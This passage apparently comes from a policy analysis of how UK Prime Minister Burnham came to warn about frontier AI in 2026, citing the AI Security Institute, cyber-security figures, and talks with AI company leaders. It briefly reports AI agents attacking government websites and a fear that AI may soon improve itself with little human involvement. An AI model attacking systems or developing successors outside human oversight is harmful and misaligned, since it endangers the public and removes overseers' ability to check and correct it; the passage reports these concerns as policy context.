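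In 2023, Sunak had justified his warnings mainly by citing the fears of developers and scientists. Burnham could cite a body of government experts with three years of experience in testing models, and he credited Sunak with creating it. He also had figures from the government's cyber-security centre showing that organisations had reported more AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. Days earlier, somebody had attacked the computers of the Department for Work and Pensions, apparently with the help of AI.

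The developers still played a part. Burnham had spoken to Amodei and Hassabis on the Saturday, the day before the date on the institute's letter, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). He told the MPs that his statement came from those conversations, from the institute and from talks with other leaders. He said that even people in the companies were "becoming worried that things are accelerating". His AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, had mentioned "extraordinary predictions from both companies and employees" in October, in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026).

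It is therefore impossible to credit the institute alone. The change of leader also complicates the case, because Burnham had promised in September, two months before he received the letter, to put AI at the top of the agenda when Britain chaired the G20. By early October, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) was describing growing pressure on Burnham's government after an Anthropic researcher resigned in protest and AI agents attacked government websites in Australia, the United States and Canada. But Narayan was refusing to "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill".

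Burnham's main new fear was that AI might soon improve itself with little or no human involvement. The institute can test a finished model for hacking skills, but it needs a company's own records to see how much of the next model the company's AI is writing. Liam Byrne, an MP, questioned Burnham at the hearing and published the exchange as *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026). He pointed out that Anthropic had recently redacted much of the evidence in an outside evaluator's report on the company's use of AI. He asked whether the companies would accept the principles Burnham had just announced, which included openness about risks and independent checks. Burnham replied that some people in the companies had told him intervention was needed.
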